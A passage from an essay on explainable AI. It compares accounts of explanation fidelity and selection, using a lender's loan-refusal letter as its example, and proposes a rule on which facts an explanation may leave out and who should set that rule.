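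This resembles Besold and Uckelman's account, except that they start from what the audience wants to know, while Nyrup and Robinson start from the purposes of whoever is discussing the explanation. Those purposes may include things the audience *ought* to be able to do. In Nyrup and Robinson's example, Mo's fridge has broken and he says that Jill understands fridges. He is right if she can repair it, even if she doesn't want to. Similarly, a regulator can say that the lender's letter fails to explain the refusal because the applicant couldn't use it to contest the decision, even though she has never thought of contesting it.

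On this view, once the purpose and audience are fixed, an explanation succeeds if the applicant can draw the right inferences from it, whether or not she is satisfied with it. The view therefore doesn't reduce to acceptance. The recipient's satisfaction doesn't matter in van Fraassen's theory either.

Nyrup and Robinson test their view on a hard case adapted from Kitcher and Salmon. An AI system predicts that a patient will not come out of a coma, and the patient's relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, then information about the stars could be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that people nearly always want the story to be accurate as well, and that giving relatives only a coherent story would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative.

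The reply turns a dispute about the word "explanation" into one about ethics, where the disagreement is easier to see. But it requires an explanation to be faithful only if someone includes accuracy among its purposes. A lender whose purpose is to prevent appeals could call its letter a good explanation, and the definition alone wouldn't show that the lender was wrong. Nyrup and Robinson acknowledge that their framework doesn't settle which purposes matter.

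"Your debts are too high" is a good explanation for an applicant who only wants a loan, but a bad one for an applicant who wants to challenge the use of postcodes. The lender can send only one letter, and it doesn't know which purpose the applicant has.

### Fidelity for the facts, the recipient for the selection

Under another proposal, the model determines which facts are available to the explainer, and the recipient's question determines which of them to mention and how to phrase them. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, distinguish *explainable information*, which can be used to explain something, from an explanation, which someone tailors to a particular person. The same information can therefore lead to different explanations for the applicant, the engineer and the regulator.

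Sovrano and Vitali's metric scores a text by how well it answers basic questions, such as why, how and what if, about each aspect of its subject. It doesn't measure fidelity. They treat truth as a separate matter and point out that some high-quality explanations turn out to be false. For example, a detailed file about a missed payment that never happened could score well.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* proposes that explainers give up completeness before fidelity. They may leave out computational steps or secondary factors as long as everything that remains is true of the model. They may also use a coarser description if it keeps the structure that matters to the decision and they signal that it is approximate. They may never cite a reason that the model didn't use. As the stakes rise, they may leave out less and must check more.

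This proposal combines the best parts of the others. It allows simplification and lets purposes guide the selection, but excludes both the missed payment and the star sign. It also suits large models, whose complete explanations would be too long to read.

Its weakness is that an explanation can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. The paper distinguishes simplification from unfaithfulness by "whether what is said holds". The lender's statements hold, since the applicant's debts were high and the model counted them against her. The letter therefore passes unless someone decides that her postcode was more than a secondary factor.

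*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) mentions that an agent that gives minimal explanations could be said to lie by omission, because it may rely on a person's false beliefs to keep the explanation simple. Suppose the applicant wrongly thinks that the lender refuses everyone with high debts, and also thinks that her own debts are low. The letter can make the refusal seem natural just by telling her that her debts are high, because she already believes that the lender refuses everyone like that.

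### What the reader takes the explanation to say

Jacovi and Goldberg would object to the letter on other grounds. They argue that what readers take an explanation to mean must be faithful to the model. Their evidence comes from the classifiers that select words before making a decision. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation because the part of the system that makes the decision receives only those words.

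But the selecting part processes the whole text, so it may in effect make the decision first. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that describes an interesting movie about the history of Iran and says that the reviewer was disappointed only by its length. The selecting part has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it predicts "negative" and passes on the word "disappointed". The deciding part did use only "disappointed", but a reader would conclude that the system had misjudged that word, when it had reacted to the name of a country.

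Selected words can also carry information that no reader would notice. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a second classifier to predict the first one's output from only the positions of the selected words. For one method applied to film reviews, the second classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the original system used the positions, but the usual definition of fidelity doesn't rule it out.

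In a different proposed order, the model first decides from the full text, a second step selects some of the words, and a third confirms that those words alone lead to the same decision. The explanation then presents the words only as evidence that supports the decision, which is accurate.

"Your debts are too high" would fail this check, because many readers would take the letter to mean that the applicant's debts alone were enough for a refusal, which is false. When measures of fidelity disagree, the readers' interpretation also shows which claim to test.

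The check still doesn't prevent every harmful omission. The stricter lender refuses anyone with high debts *or* a flagged postcode. If an applicant has both, her debts alone are enough for a refusal, so a letter that cites only them passes the check, even on the natural reading. She might then spend two years paying them off, apply again, and be refused because of her postcode.

### A rule for leaving things out

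Explainers therefore need a rule for choosing what to include, as well as the requirement that every statement be true. One simple rule is that they must not leave out anything that would change what the recipient would do or contest.

| Fact the letter might leave out | What the applicant might do if she knew it | May the lender leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Her postcode led to the refusal together with her debts | Apply again after moving, or complain about the treatment of her area | No |
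| The address the lender has on file | Correct it if it is out of date | No |
| Her job history did not affect the decision | Stop putting off a change of job | Not if she is likely to think it mattered |
| The joint effect of debt and postcode on the score is 0.6 | Nothing | Yes |

The third row shows that the rule sometimes requires an explainer to mention a fact that made no difference. Many applicants would believe that a short job history counts against them, and some would stay in a bad job because of that belief.

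A letter that follows the rule can still be short: "We refused your application because you have high debts and our records show that you live in an area we have flagged. We would have approved it if either had been different. The length of your job history did not affect the decision." With the address added, this letter covers everything in the table that the lender must disclose, but the applicant may like it less than the original.

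The stricter lender would have to mention both reasons too and explain that changing only one would not have been enough. The rule also covers the applicant who has moved out of the flagged postcode, since she would contest the decision as soon as she saw the old address.

### Problems with the rule

Taken literally, the rule gives the least information to the people who are least likely to act. If an applicant trusts her bank completely, or has given up expecting fair treatment, learning about her postcode might not change what she does. The lender could then leave it out, and her acceptance would again determine how much she hears. A better test is whether the fact would give people in her position a good reason to act or object. This test is also easier for the lender to apply, because it can't know what each applicant would do.

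Researchers could test much of this by giving some people a short letter and others a fuller one, then asking both groups what they would do next. If mentioning the postcode changed many people's plans, the lender couldn't leave it out. If the groups' plans didn't differ, researchers would need to interpret the result more carefully, because participants might have missed the point of the fuller letter. Kim's questions about what would have happened if the facts had been different would help detect that.

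The rule also doesn't stop a lender from mentioning the postcode only on page thirty of a letter. A very long letter leaves nothing out, but it returns the applicant to Horn A. Explainers therefore have to make sure that people can find and understand the facts the rule protects.

Some recipients would use the information to cheat. A fraudster who learns from a bank exactly which transactions triggered its alarm will change what he does. An exception for such cases seems unavoidable, but a lender could abuse it by treating every applicant as a potential cheat. The European authorities and courts that already weigh trade secrets against the right to an explanation could also judge claims that an explanation would enable cheating.

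Both demands are hardest to meet when very many facts about a model's decision would each give the applicant a reason to act. Sometimes a general statement covers them all, as with the lender that refuses anyone who has more than ten of twenty warning signs. When no short statement does, a lender could begin with the changes that are most realistic for the applicant, disclose anything she would have grounds to contest, and tell her how to get the rest. If even that were too long to understand, Rudin's argument would fully apply. The lender couldn't adequately explain the model's decisions to the people they affect, and for a decision as important as a loan, it should use a different model.

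### Who chooses the rule

The applicant can't choose the rule alone. She can tell the lender what she wants to know, and that should influence the letter, but she can't ask about a factor she has never heard of. The lender shouldn't choose the rule either, because lenders benefit when people don't complain.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* says that experts in the field and the organisation using the system should decide which factors an explanation must always include. This is better than leaving the decision to the software. It may work in a hospital, where doctors and managers usually want readers of an explanation to notice mistakes. It may work less well in lending, where the organisation has often made the decision that the recipient might contest.

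A legislature or regulator should therefore set the rule before any lender knows which facts it would have to disclose. Lending experts can advise on what applicants can change, and groups that represent applicants can advise on what applicants are likely to contest. The lender would then apply the rule to its own model, and an outside auditor with access to the model would check the result.

The rule can't rest on the experts' knowledge alone, because the rule also depends on what counts as a good reason to object. Since April 2026, an American applicant may have fewer legal grounds under Regulation B for challenging the use of her postcode. If "contest" meant only "challenge in court", a change in the law could let lenders stop mentioning postcodes just when applicants had lost another protection. People also contest decisions by complaining to the lender, talking to a journalist, writing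 to their representative or going to another lender. A rule that counted these would still require the lender to tell the applicant that it used her postcode.
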